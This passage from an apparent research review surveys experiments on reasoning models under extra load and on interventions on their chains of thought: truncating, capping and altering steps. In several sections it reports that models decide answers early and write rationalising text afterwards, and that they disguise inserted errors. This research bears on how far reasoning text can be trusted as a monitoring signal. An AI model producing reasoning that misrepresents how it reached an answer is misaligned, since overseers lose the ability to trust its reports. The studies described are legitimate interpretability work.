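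In the second-task experiment, the models had to report the result of the second task along with their answer. When that task was multiplying two numbers, such as 34 and 26, the prompt told them not to show the working.

| Second task | Word problems | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 97.2% | 45.0% |
| Remember three words | 88.5% | 95.9% | 38.5% |
| Count "the" | 82.2% | 94.8% | 40.8% |
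| Multiply two numbers | 85.1% | 94.3% | 38.6% |

The averages for word problems combine models that responded very differently to a second task. Llama 3.1 8B got only 58.5% right without one, but 73% when it also had to remember three words and 70% when it also had to multiply. The other four models lost accuracy in every case. Their accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points when they had to remember words, 6.8 when they had to count and 6.9 when they had to multiply. Gupta and colleagues don't explain Llama's improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a second task simply uses up something the model needs. The additional instruction may have changed how Llama answered.

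The experiment had no condition in which the models saw the same instruction but could ignore it, so it can't separate the effect of the second task from the effect of the words that describe it. Prompt length alone is unlikely to explain the loss in accuracy, because going from one word problem to ten in the same prompt lowered average accuracy by only 1.5 points, while a short instruction to count "the" lowered it by 6.1. The unusual instruction or the extra item in the answer could still have caused part of the loss.

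Distractors also lower scores in more realistic settings. Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two larger Qwen models questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Average scores fell by 26.9 points for contracts when the prompt contained many irrelevant passages, and by 22 points for scientific papers when it contained six.

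### A score for load inside the network

Accuracy doesn't show why a prompt was difficult, so Gupta and colleagues tried to measure load from a model's internal activity before it wrote anything. They ran each prompt through the model once and extracted 30 features, including how strong the activity was, how much it changed from layer to layer, and how closely the representations of the context and the question matched. They then trained a small network to turn these features into a load score between 0 and 1, using pairs of prompts that contained the same problem with more and less load.

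Gupta and colleagues tested how often the Extraneous Load Score ranked a random loaded prompt above a random unloaded one, which guessing would do half the time. On problems that were not in the training data, the score was right 99.9% of the time for second tasks and 99.8% for shuffling, but only 70.5% when the model had to infer something. The score also seems to measure something other than difficulty. When they used harder word problems with the same presentation, accuracy fell by 16.9 points, but the score moved by only about 6% of the usual difference between loaded and unloaded prompts.

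But the near-perfect figure for second tasks may not mean much, because every prompt with a second task contains a block of instructions that the others lack, and a classifier could learn to detect that block. A simpler classifier that used only the activity at the end of the question also separated these prompts perfectly.

A better test of the score uses a kind of load that was absent from its training data. When the researchers left second tasks out of the training data, the score ranked only 45.8% of the comparisons correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Four pairs of examples were enough to raise this to 97.1%. The score transferred well to extra distractors and fairly well to shuffling, but poorly to the other changes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no single direction in the network's activity corresponds to load in general. The term "load" therefore covers several different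 disturbances. Similarly, different memory tasks affected people differently in Deck and colleagues' experiment.

### Length, difficulty and distractors

Adding distractors usually makes a prompt longer, so it is hard to tell whether the distractors or the length affects the model's performance. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) designed the logic puzzles in *CogniLoad* so that they could set length, difficulty and the share of relevant statements separately. Each puzzle first describes several people, for example by the color of their socks and the music they last listened to. It then lists changes, such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." The model has to apply the changes in order and answer a question about one person.

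Difficulty sets the number of people and attributes and how complicated each change can be. Length is the number of statements, from 20 to 250. A relevant statement changes something about the person in the question, and a distractor changes something only about other people. The researchers tested 22 reasoning models on 140 combinations of these settings, with up to 14,000 puzzles for each model.

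Length had the strongest effect on accuracy. The accuracy of a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning fell from 89% with 20 statements to 66% with 50. With 250 statements, only GPT-5 (76%) and o3 (68%) were right more than half the time. Greater difficulty also lowered accuracy, but GPT-5 still averaged 82% at the highest setting.

To compare models, Kaiser and colleagues fitted the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier example of people under load, on which a model is right half the time when *x* is 0. For GPT-5,

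*x* = 17.34 − 0.39*d* − 5.11 log₁₀ *N* − 7.04*r* + 5.62*r*²,

where *d* is the difficulty, *N* is the number of statements and *r* is the share of them that are relevant. At the average difficulty of 5.2 and with half the statements relevant, this comes to about 13.2 − 5.11 log₁₀ *N*. GPT-5 should therefore be right half the time when log₁₀ *N* is 2.58, or at about 383 statements. The same calculation gives 105 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 54 for Qwen3-32B. The figure for GPT-5 is an extrapolation, since no puzzle had more than 250 statements.

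Most models did worst when between a quarter and half of the statements were relevant, rather than when there were the most distractors. GPT-5 scored 97% with the fewest relevant statements, 89% at its lowest point and 91% with the most. Kaiser and colleagues, in the version presented at ICLR 2026, attribute this U-shaped pattern to two competing effects of a higher share of relevant statements.

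The puzzle design makes this conflict unavoidable because the total number of statements is fixed, so removing a distractor means adding a relevant change. In a puzzle with 20 statements, one statement changes the person in the question when the relevant share is 5%, and 19 do when it is 95%. Distractors never affect that person, so a model could in principle ignore everyone else. It would then only need to find one or two relevant lines in a puzzle full of distractors, but would have to follow a long chain of updates in a puzzle with hardly any. When Kaiser and colleagues vary extraneous load, they therefore also change the number of steps in the main problem.

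Some failures on long puzzles occurred because the model reached the token limit, not because it lost track. The prompt and response together could contain at most 32,000 tokens. Of the 350 puzzles with 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached this limit on 280, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 268, and GPT-5 on 32. The Gemini models reached it more often because they wrote more per statement. Among the other failures, the most common was an answer in the right form with the wrong value, such as the wrong color of socks.

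Kaiser and colleagues also found that in 17 of the 22 models, length and difficulty together lowered accuracy by more than their separate effects would predict. They found no such interaction in GPT-5 or o3. These experiments tested the effects of extra material and extra steps on a model answering a single question, not the effect of adding a second task.

### Formatting rules as the second task

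Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on the way home, while busy with something else. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested three language models in a similar situation. The prompts contained a formatting rule, such as writing only in capitals or ending with a certain phrase, and one or more tasks to do at the same time.

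The models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time when the prompt contained only the original writing request, and 67% to 72% of the time when five school mathematics problems came after it. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the response and hardly at all for rules about what to avoid, such as commas.

Many of these failures look more like misunderstandings than lapses of memory. One prompt asked for a song that ended in "Peace!" with nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended its song correctly and then wrote the summary, which counted as a failure. Mittal examined 187 cases in which a model got the added task right but broke the rule. In 55 of them, the model followed the rule in the first part of its response but not in the second. It may have treated the rule as applying only to the first part.

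Mittal found that compliance returned to 90–100% when the prompt put the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a general reminder to follow the formatting instructions. But those prompts also left out the original writing request, which gave the models less to do, so the improvement can't be credited to the heading and reminder alone.

The most striking result goes the other way, from the formatting rule to the mathematics. According to the paper's summary, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 27%. These figures don't compare like with like. The 93% is for a single problem with no formatting rule, and the 27% is for three problems in one prompt with a formatting rule. Mittal didn't test three problems without a rule, so the fall could be due to the rule, the additional problems or both. The results that can be compared are much less dramatic:

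| Model | One problem, no rule | One problem, with a rule | Three problems, with a rule | Five problems, with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 93.3% | 85.9% | 26.7% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.4% | 83.3% | 64.4% | 61.1% |

Adding a rule to one problem lowered o4-mini's score by 7.4 points. The model also did twice as well with five problems as with three, which would be odd if the mathematics steadily used up a limited resource. The way Mittal ran and scored the test may have contributed to these results. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, which is tight for a reasoning model solving several problems. Mittal scored the last number in each response, and some formatting rules could change that number. Mittal suggests that o4-mini gave up mathematical accuracy to follow the rule, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

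### Separating the task from the text

Only the first two experiments compare a second task with similar material that demands little or nothing. Their controls have different weaknesses:

| Experiment | What it compares with the second task | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Emura and Sugawara | The same mixture of words and sums, which the model ignores | The instructions, and the numbers the model writes before it answers |
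| Dai and Fan | Text of similar length with an easy question | The content of the text |
| Gupta and colleagues | The problem without the extra instruction | The instruction and the extra item in the answer |
| Mittal | One task without the other | The length of the prompt and response, and what the rule seems to apply to |

The pointer chain lowered Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of normal, while text of similar length left it at 90% or more. This is the best evidence that a second task has an effect beyond that of added text. The evidence from GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini is weaker because those models were also told in the prompt that the sums mattered more than the question.

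Dai and Fan note that even the pointer chain result, though consistent with a shared resource, could come from other kinds of interference between the tasks. For example, the chain might change how Claude Sonnet 5 counts without using up anything that counting needs.

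## Shortening, capping or corrupting the reasoning text

In the second-task experiments, a model could write as much as it liked before answering. Other experiments interfere with the text itself. Researchers cut a finished CoT short and ask for the answer, cap how much a model may write, or change a line and let the model continue. (Banning the text altogether gives the no-CoT accuracy discussed earlier.)

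Cutting a CoT short tests whether the answer had stopped changing by that point, and capping its length tests how well the model performs with less room to reason. Changing a line, such as the one with 27 in the chain of sums, tests whether the later steps depend on it.

### Cutting the text short

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four tests that many later studies have adapted:

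| Test | What happens to the CoT | What it checks for |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The researchers cut it after each sentence and ask for the answer | An answer that was settled before the CoT ended |
| Added mistakes | They replace one sentence with a wrong version, and the model continues from there | The same |
| Paraphrase | Another model, which can't see the question, rewords the beginning | Information hidden in the choice of words |
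| Filler tokens | They replace the whole CoT with dots | A benefit that comes only from extra computation |

They tried these on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tests. For early answering, they recorded how often the answer after a cut matched the answer after the complete CoT. Their summary score is roughly the average share of answers that differed, taken over all the places where they could cut. It is 0 if cutting never changes the answer. These are the scores for four of the tests:

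| Test | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended on its CoT most in algebra, where it did badly without one. On the logic questions, the CoT changed a fair number of answers but raised accuracy by only 1 point. Many of those changes must have been from right to wrong or from one wrong answer to another, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the answers depend on the CoT.

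Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a CoT more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, the answers depended less on the CoT when the model was larger or the sum was easier. This suggests that a weak model can depend on reasoning text that a strong model doesn't need.

Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, and dots didn't improve it. The filler experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 showed that the result for dots no longer holds for models in general. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar gains from filler in open models, but only when the filler came between the question and the answer. Kimi K2.5 could write the filler itself when told not to reason in words. In the attempts where it wrote 25 dots, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2%.

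The CoTs in the 2023 experiments were about four sentences long, while reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot experiment on a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 500 competition mathematics problems. They kept the first part of each CoT and added a sentence saying that there was enough information to answer. Of the problems it had originally solved, the model still solved over 90% with three quarters of its text, about 75% with half, and nearly 50% with a quarter.

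Han and colleagues conclude that the model gathers most of the crucial information early in its reasoning, but about a quarter of the problems it had solved needed something from the second half. The pilot had no condition without any reasoning text, so it's unclear how many of the answers that stayed correct needed even the first quarter. Some wrong answers became right after a cut, which Han and colleagues take as a sign of overthinking. But a second attempt at a hard problem can also succeed by luck, and they didn't compare cutting the text with running the model again.

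How early a model's answer stops changing depends heavily on the task. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for its answer after every sentence of its reasoning and calculated how far through the reasoning the answer last changed. If it last changed at the seventh sentence out of ten, the ratio is 0.7. The most common ratios were close to 0 for factual questions like those people type into a search engine, around 0.8 for school and competition mathematics, and close to 0.9 for graduate-level science and the hardest mathematics problems.

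Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used the same method on several models. Averaged over all their tasks, the answer of the smallest one, Qwen3-4B, changed in only 32% of queries. When it did change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The average combines very different tasks, though:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Queries in which the answer never changed | Share of the CoT written after the last change, if there was one |
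|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67% | 43% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 24% | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 45% |
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 57% |

On mathematics problems, the answer changed in about three quarters of cases. These figures count a new answer only if it lasted for several sentences. Without this rule, the mathematics answers changed about seven times on average instead of fewer than two.

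The tool-choice result fits with evidence from inside the network. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe that predicted whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal activity towards the other choice, between 7% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and the test. The CoT then often gave reasons for the new choice.

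### What an early answer means

A forced answer shows what a model would say if it had to stop, which may differ from what it had already worked out. Suppose a model working through the chain of sums has written "9 × 3 = 27" and has four operations left. If it can do those four operations in a forward pass, it will answer 36 even if it had not computed 36 before the interruption. The answer would then look settled because the model finished the problem without writing when it was forced to answer. Better no-CoT reasoning would therefore make answers seem to settle earlier, even if the model's behavior without interruption stayed the same.

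Probes avoid this problem because they don't require the model to give an answer. Goodfire's researchers combined probes with forced answers and added a second language model that read the chain of thought so far and reported whether it pointed to a final answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can detect one in the text, the first model is writing as though it had not yet reached an answer.

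They found this on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall. Forced answers and probes were accurate from the start, while the reader became accurate only later in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three improved gradually. Their measure compares how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise through the text, and 0 means they rise together. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, but for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227. The contrast between performative and necessary text is therefore much clearer in DeepSeek-R1.

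Goodfire's researchers also looked at where a CoT backtracks or announces a sudden realization. These moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. It was less clear that they occurred at the same point in the text as the shifts.

Text that comes after the last change isn't necessarily useless. Someone who checks a bill and finds the total correct has learned something, though the total is the same. And the last change can only be identified afterwards. Liu and Wang tried stopping a model as soon as it had given the same answer several times in a row:

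| R1-Qwen-32B | Full CoT | Stopped after repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| School mathematics | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 73.3% | 13.3% |

On the AIME problems, the model evidently often repeated a wrong answer several times before finding the right one. Datta and colleagues did better with a probe trained to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. It saved about 500 tokens per query with Qwen3-4B and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Their results show a lot of redundant text, but "decide early and explain later" describes how models choose a tool much better than how they do mathematics.

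### Capping the number of tokens

To cut a CoT, the researcher keeps the model's normal reasoning up to some point and then asks for an answer. A cap usually applies to the whole response, so a model that starts a long CoT may reach the limit before it answers.

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) capped four models at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the tokens they normally used. The problems came from AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. When capped at 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with a chain of thought, compared with 53% when the prompt told it to answer directly. At 30%, the scores were 7% and 47%. These scores fit a set of 30 problems, in which case 17% and 53% would be 5 and 16 problems.

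Gemini 3 Flash showed the same reversal at the tightest cap, solving 17% of the problems with a truncated CoT and 67% when it answered directly. Grok 4.1 did not show the reversal. It solved 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 97% with 70% of them. The form of the reasoning also mattered. With a 30% cap, Gemini solved 43% when it had to reason in computer code and none when it had to use ordinary language.

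Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models. A truncated CoT might contain a premise without its conclusion, and the model might then invent an ending that contradicts what it wrote. They think code holds up better when truncated because half a loop still shows what the programmer intended. Their experiment doesn't test these possible explanations, and scores would also be low if most responses stopped before reaching an answer.

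Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, give a formula that makes it easier to see how much a cap costs in this way. For a budget of *b* tokens,

accuracy(*b*) = *F* × *a*(finished) + (1 − *F*) × *a*(cut off),

where *F* is the share of CoTs that finish within the budget, *a*(finished) is the accuracy of those responses, and *a*(cut off) is the accuracy of the rest. They measured all three for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. With a budget of 512 tokens, the model was right 99.0% of the time if it finished and 31.8% of the time if it was cut off.

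If 60% of the CoTs finished, overall accuracy would be 0.60 × 99.0% + 0.40 × 31.8%, or about 72%. Only 37.4% actually finished, and the same calculation gives 56.9%, which matches the observed accuracy.

The formula has to match, since it only splits the responses into two groups and averages them. Its use is in showing which quantity is responsible for a low score. Here the model reasoned almost perfectly whenever it got to the end, so 56.9% says more about how long its CoTs were than about how well it reasoned. (The 99.0% is probably flattering, since easier problems tend to have shorter CoTs. If a larger budget let the harder ones finish, the accuracy of finished responses might fall.)

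Nie and colleagues compared this with Qwen's ordinary mode, which skips the long block of reasoning:

| Model and budget | CoTs that finished | Accuracy with long reasoning | Accuracy in ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 256 tokens | 1.4% | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 512 tokens | 37.4% | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 512 tokens | 0.7% | 18.4% | 95.5% |

The larger model did much worse under the cap because it wrote longer CoTs. Its long-reasoning score at 512 tokens would make it look far worse at grade-school mathematics than the smaller model, although it does better than the smaller model in ordinary mode.

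The formula also gives the share of CoTs that would have to finish for long reasoning to catch up. For Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens it is

(93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) = 0.91,

if the accuracy of each group stayed the same. In the experiment, long reasoning drew level only at 2,048 tokens.

However, ordinary-mode responses on GSM8K averaged about 150 tokens, which is enough to write out a short solution, so ordinary mode isn't a no-CoT condition. The table compares a long CoT that often gets cut off with a short one that usually finishes, so it doesn't show that writing nothing is better than writing half a solution.

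### Whether unfinished reasoning misleads

The formula can account for DeepSeek-V3.2's 17% even if no text misled the model. If the model was always right when it finished and always wrong when it didn't, 17% would mean that 17% of its CoTs fitted into half the usual length. Su and colleagues don't report how many responses finished, so we can't tell how close this is to what happened.

Han and colleagues also gave a model half of its usual reasoning, and it kept about three quarters of its correct answers. After the cut, they added a sentence prompting the model to answer, which could explain much of the difference. Their problems were also easier, and Liu and Wang's results suggest that a model working on AIME problems needs most of its CoT before the right answer appears. The two experiments also used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

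A better test gives the model the unfinished reasoning and separate space for an answer. Nie and colleagues did this on 500 competition mathematics problems. They compared two systems that first tried each problem in ordinary mode and used long reasoning only if that attempt didn't finish. In one, the reasoning and the answer shared a token budget. In the other, a separate step read the reasoning, finished or not, and wrote the answer. The separate step improved accuracy by 12.2 points with a reasoning budget of 2,048 tokens, and by 2.2 points with a budget of 4,096, at which far more CoTs finished.

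This is evidence against the idea that unfinished reasoning is generally harmful. The separate step might have solved some problems from scratch, so the partial text may not account for the whole gain. But if the text had been badly misleading, the system that read it should not have done better.

How a researcher obtains the answer also affects the score. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared two ways of getting answers from unfinished chains of thought. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, accuracy was 71.7% when the reasoning model had to answer immediately and 75.8% when a different model read the text and answered. The second model could answer many of the questions without seeing any reasoning, so its higher score doesn't mean it made better use of the text.

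### Altering a step

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, using problems the model had already solved in at least three written steps. Jia and Mu changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. In mathematics problems, they changed a number or an operation. In other questions, they inserted a verbal error, such as a confident statement of the wrong answer or a reason to reject the right one.

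They sorted the continuations by whether the model carried on correctly without mentioning the error, pointed it out and corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model followed the error, with its normal accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier models.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
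|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on tasks that the model found harder. Jia and Mu describe this as a change from decorative to load-bearing text. However, the grade-school problems mostly had altered numbers and the other tasks had verbal errors, so the type of alteration might explain the difference. They therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma:

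| Alteration | Grade-school mathematics | Hard multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal error | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors spread more on the harder task with either type of alteration. In a statistical model that Jia and Mu fitted to all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of alteration for 0.8%. The size of the numerical change made little difference.

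The results in the small table are more mixed than that calculation suggests. On hard arithmetic, changed numbers spread errors more than three times as often as verbal errors did, which makes sense because later steps use the numbers. The statistical model treated hard arithmetic as its own difficulty level, so it may have attributed some of that effect to difficulty. On two other tasks, logical expressions and object counting, changed numbers spread slightly less often than verbal errors.

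Jia and Mu regard a comparison within MMLU as their cleanest evidence, because all its questions have the same format. Errors spread in 7.5% of continuations on the high-school psychology questions and 53.7% on the global facts questions. But factual questions usually don't require several steps of reasoning. A model that is unsure of a fact may simply adopt a wrong answer stated confidently in its own CoT. That shows that the text can influence the answer, but not that the model normally works out the answer by writing.

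The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. Two people labelled a random sample and found that errors had spread in 24% of continuations on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on grade-school mathematics. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, but the differences between them were smaller.

### Models that correct themselves

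DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned to reason in long CoTs from a model trained with reinforcement learning, behaved differently from the other two models. Errors seldom spread, even on tasks it often got wrong. By the main scoring method, it explicitly corrected the error in 46% of its continuations on MMLU and 42% on BIG-Bench Hard.

Those two figures are uncertain because it's hard to tell whether a model corrected the error or ignored it and carried on correctly. When Jia and Mu reworded the instructions for the scoring model, the share of Gemma's correct continuations that it labelled as ignoring the error varied from 4% to 89%. The human labellers also found fewer corrections than the main scoring method did. The low rate at which errors spread doesn't depend on this distinction.

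von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found the same resilience in nine reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They inserted wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters, passages from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated CoT. The models then continued eight times from each altered text. In most conditions, they got at least five of the eight right on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

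Recovery took extra writing, and irrelevant or misleading material could make a CoT more than three times as long as usual. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this extra work, as it would have for the people who counted backwards while solving easy puzzles. Because of the extra length, the same alteration could do far more harm to a model with a token budget.

Rewording a chain of thought without changing its meaning lowered accuracy, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found almost no effect. By Lanham and colleagues' reasoning, such a drop could mean that the original wording carried hidden information. Von Recum and colleagues' simpler explanation is that the rewording removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". After a rewording, the models wrote less and expressed less doubt, while other changes tended to trigger doubt and help them recover.

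Every model in this experiment could solve every problem before the changes. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability, where Jia and Mu saw errors spread most.

### When the alteration changes the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) show that a model may have needed its reasoning text even if it still gets the right answer after someone alters that text. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing. For 111 + 435, the chain of thought (CoT) contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and looked at the next result, which should be 641 if the model used the altered number.

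Across five steps in 256 such sums, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the step where it only had to copy the finished total, it gave the original total about half the time. The usual interpretation is that the model was partly ignoring its own text.

They then looked at the model's attention. Perhaps the model normally relies on the 511, but turns to other parts of the text when the number looks wrong. To check, they recorded the attention weights from 20 unaltered sums and forced the model to use them on altered ones. For the step in the example, the results were:

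| Attention while the model reads the altered number | How often it follows the alteration |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to the pattern from unaltered sums | 73.3% |
| Fixed to the pattern from other altered sums | 14.7% |

The last row is a control showing that fixing the attention doesn't by itself make the model follow the alteration, so the particular attention pattern must matter. The natural interpretation is that the model usually relies on the number but shifts its attention when the number is wrong. The ordinary test, at 21.1%, would then greatly underestimate how much the model uses this step when it is unaltered.

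The evidence comes mainly from one step in easy sums, and most other steps showed a weaker effect. Forcing a model to use attention weights from different problems is also artificial, so the figure may not be 73.3% in normal operation. Still, the experiment shows that an intervention can change the process it is supposed to measure.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely and classified 60 of the results by hand. In 73% of them, the model openly corrected the error, and in 3% it followed the error to a wrong total. In 13% it reasoned from the wrong number but still gave the right total. In 10% it added a step that made the error look intentional. For example, after 252 + 100 was changed to 252 + 500, it subtracted 325 to get the correct 427. The last two kinds suggest that the model had another way to get the answer. An open correction is harder to interpret, since the model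 could have noticed the mistake by checking the sum or because it already had the right total.

Errors in the reasoning text may spread less on easy problems because the model can notice them more easily. A model can check 9 × 3 in a forward pass and reject 28, but it may have no quick way to check a line of hard arithmetic. Errors would then spread more on hard problems even if the model relied on its text equally in both cases. Jia and Mu instead infer that the text on easy problems is decorative, because errors in it rarely spread. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't measure what the model would have done with an unaltered step.

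Models don't seem to be good at reporting such changes. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent reasoning models detected edits with only modest accuracy and struggled to say what had changed. The models did about as well with other models' chains of thought as with their own. This doesn't contradict the Brown experiment, since a model's attention can shift away from a wrong number even if the model can't say that someone changed it.

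One alternative is to use only text the model would have written itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a CoT partway through, let the model continue it many times, and picked out continuations with the property they wanted to study. In decision-making tasks, text inserted by the researchers had small and unstable effects compared with text chosen this way. The method is less useful for studying blatant mistakes, such as 9 × 3 = 28, because a capable model might almost never write one.

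## Whether the pattern of decline separates reasoning from pattern matching

Most of the experiments so far measured how much worse a model gets under a load. A more ambitious idea is to look at which problems get worse. An experimenter could give a model chains of two, ten and twenty operations, with and without the same load, and try to tell from the losses whether the model carries out the steps or takes a shortcut. The argument has three premises:

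1. Carrying out steps takes a resource that shortcuts don't need.
2. The load takes away that resource and nothing else.
3. The model works in the same way with the load as without it.

If these assumptions are true, a performance loss that grows with the number of steps is a sign of multi-step reasoning, and no loss at any length is a sign of a shortcut. De Neys's argument about syllogisms had much the same form, but it used conflict problems instead of long chains of steps.

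### One number for every step

In the simplest case, a model gets each step right with probability *q*, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. Its accuracy on a problem with *k* steps is then *q*^*k*. A shortcut skips the steps, so its accuracy might be the same, say 85%, however many steps the problem has.

Now suppose a load lowers *q* from 0.99 to 0.95:

| Steps | Step by step, no load | Step by step, load | Shortcut, with or without load |
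|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 85% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 85% |

A four-point drop in accuracy on a single step would be easy to miss, but over twenty steps it eliminates more than half of the model's correct answers.

With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 54 points, at around 40 steps. By 200 steps it has shrunk to 13 points, because the model without a load is right only 13% of the time. An experimenter who tested only very long problems could see the effect of the load shrink and wrongly suspect a shortcut.

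Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps at which accuracy falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *q*. Accuracy falls to one half after about 14 steps if *q* is 0.95, 69 if it is 0.99, and 693 if it is 0.999. They use the formula only as an illustration, since real models sometimes correct themselves and their accuracy per step changes during a task.

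### A shortcut with the same curve

A shortcut's accuracy can vary with problem length. Suppose a model answers by matching each problem to similar ones in its training data, which contained many short problems and few long ones, so the match gets weaker as problems get longer. Let *x* be the strength of the match, which sets the probability of a correct answer through the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier sections. Suppose *x* is 3.9 for two steps, 2.2 for ten and 1.5 for twenty, and a load makes prompts look less familiar, lowering *x* by 1.8 at every length.

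| Steps | Shortcut, no load | Shortcut, load | Step by step, load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 89% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 43% | 36% |

The two methods give the same percentages without a load and differ noticeably under load only at twenty steps, where 100 problems would not be enough to tell 43% from 36% reliably. The load weakens the match by the same amount at every length, but the shape of the curve makes accuracy fall more on longer problems. A single process could explain in the same way why a memory load hurts people mainly on hard problems.

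A load can also take away a resource that shortcuts need. The analogies in CogLoadBench mostly require spotting a pattern and applying it once, yet accuracy on them fell by about half when the prompt contained 19 others. The argument could still hold if a shortcut needs no more attention for longer problems than for shorter ones, but only if it also works equally well at every length.

Shortcuts learned from examples can depend heavily on length. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that the researchers knew everything the models had seen. The models applied two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The models wrote down the string after the first operation and then the answer. Starting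 from ABCD, replacing and then moving gives NOPQ and then OPQN.

The models got 100% of complete responses right on combinations from their training. When they were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which was moving twice, they got 0.01% right. They always produced the correct intermediate string but almost never the correct answer, apparently because they took the first step and then continued as they would for a pair from their training.

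In another test, the models had learned to replace and then move, but the prompt asked them to move and then replace. The intermediate string was always wrong, but the final answer was always right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Grading only the answers would have given the models a perfect score.

Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, tending to add or drop letters to return to the usual length. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations failed when that number changed. But a model quickly learned an unfamiliar combination during further training in which only about 0.015% of the examples were of a new kind. The network's size hadn't changed, so the earlier failure came from a lack of examples rather than a lack of layers or room to write. That kind of failure can occur without any load.

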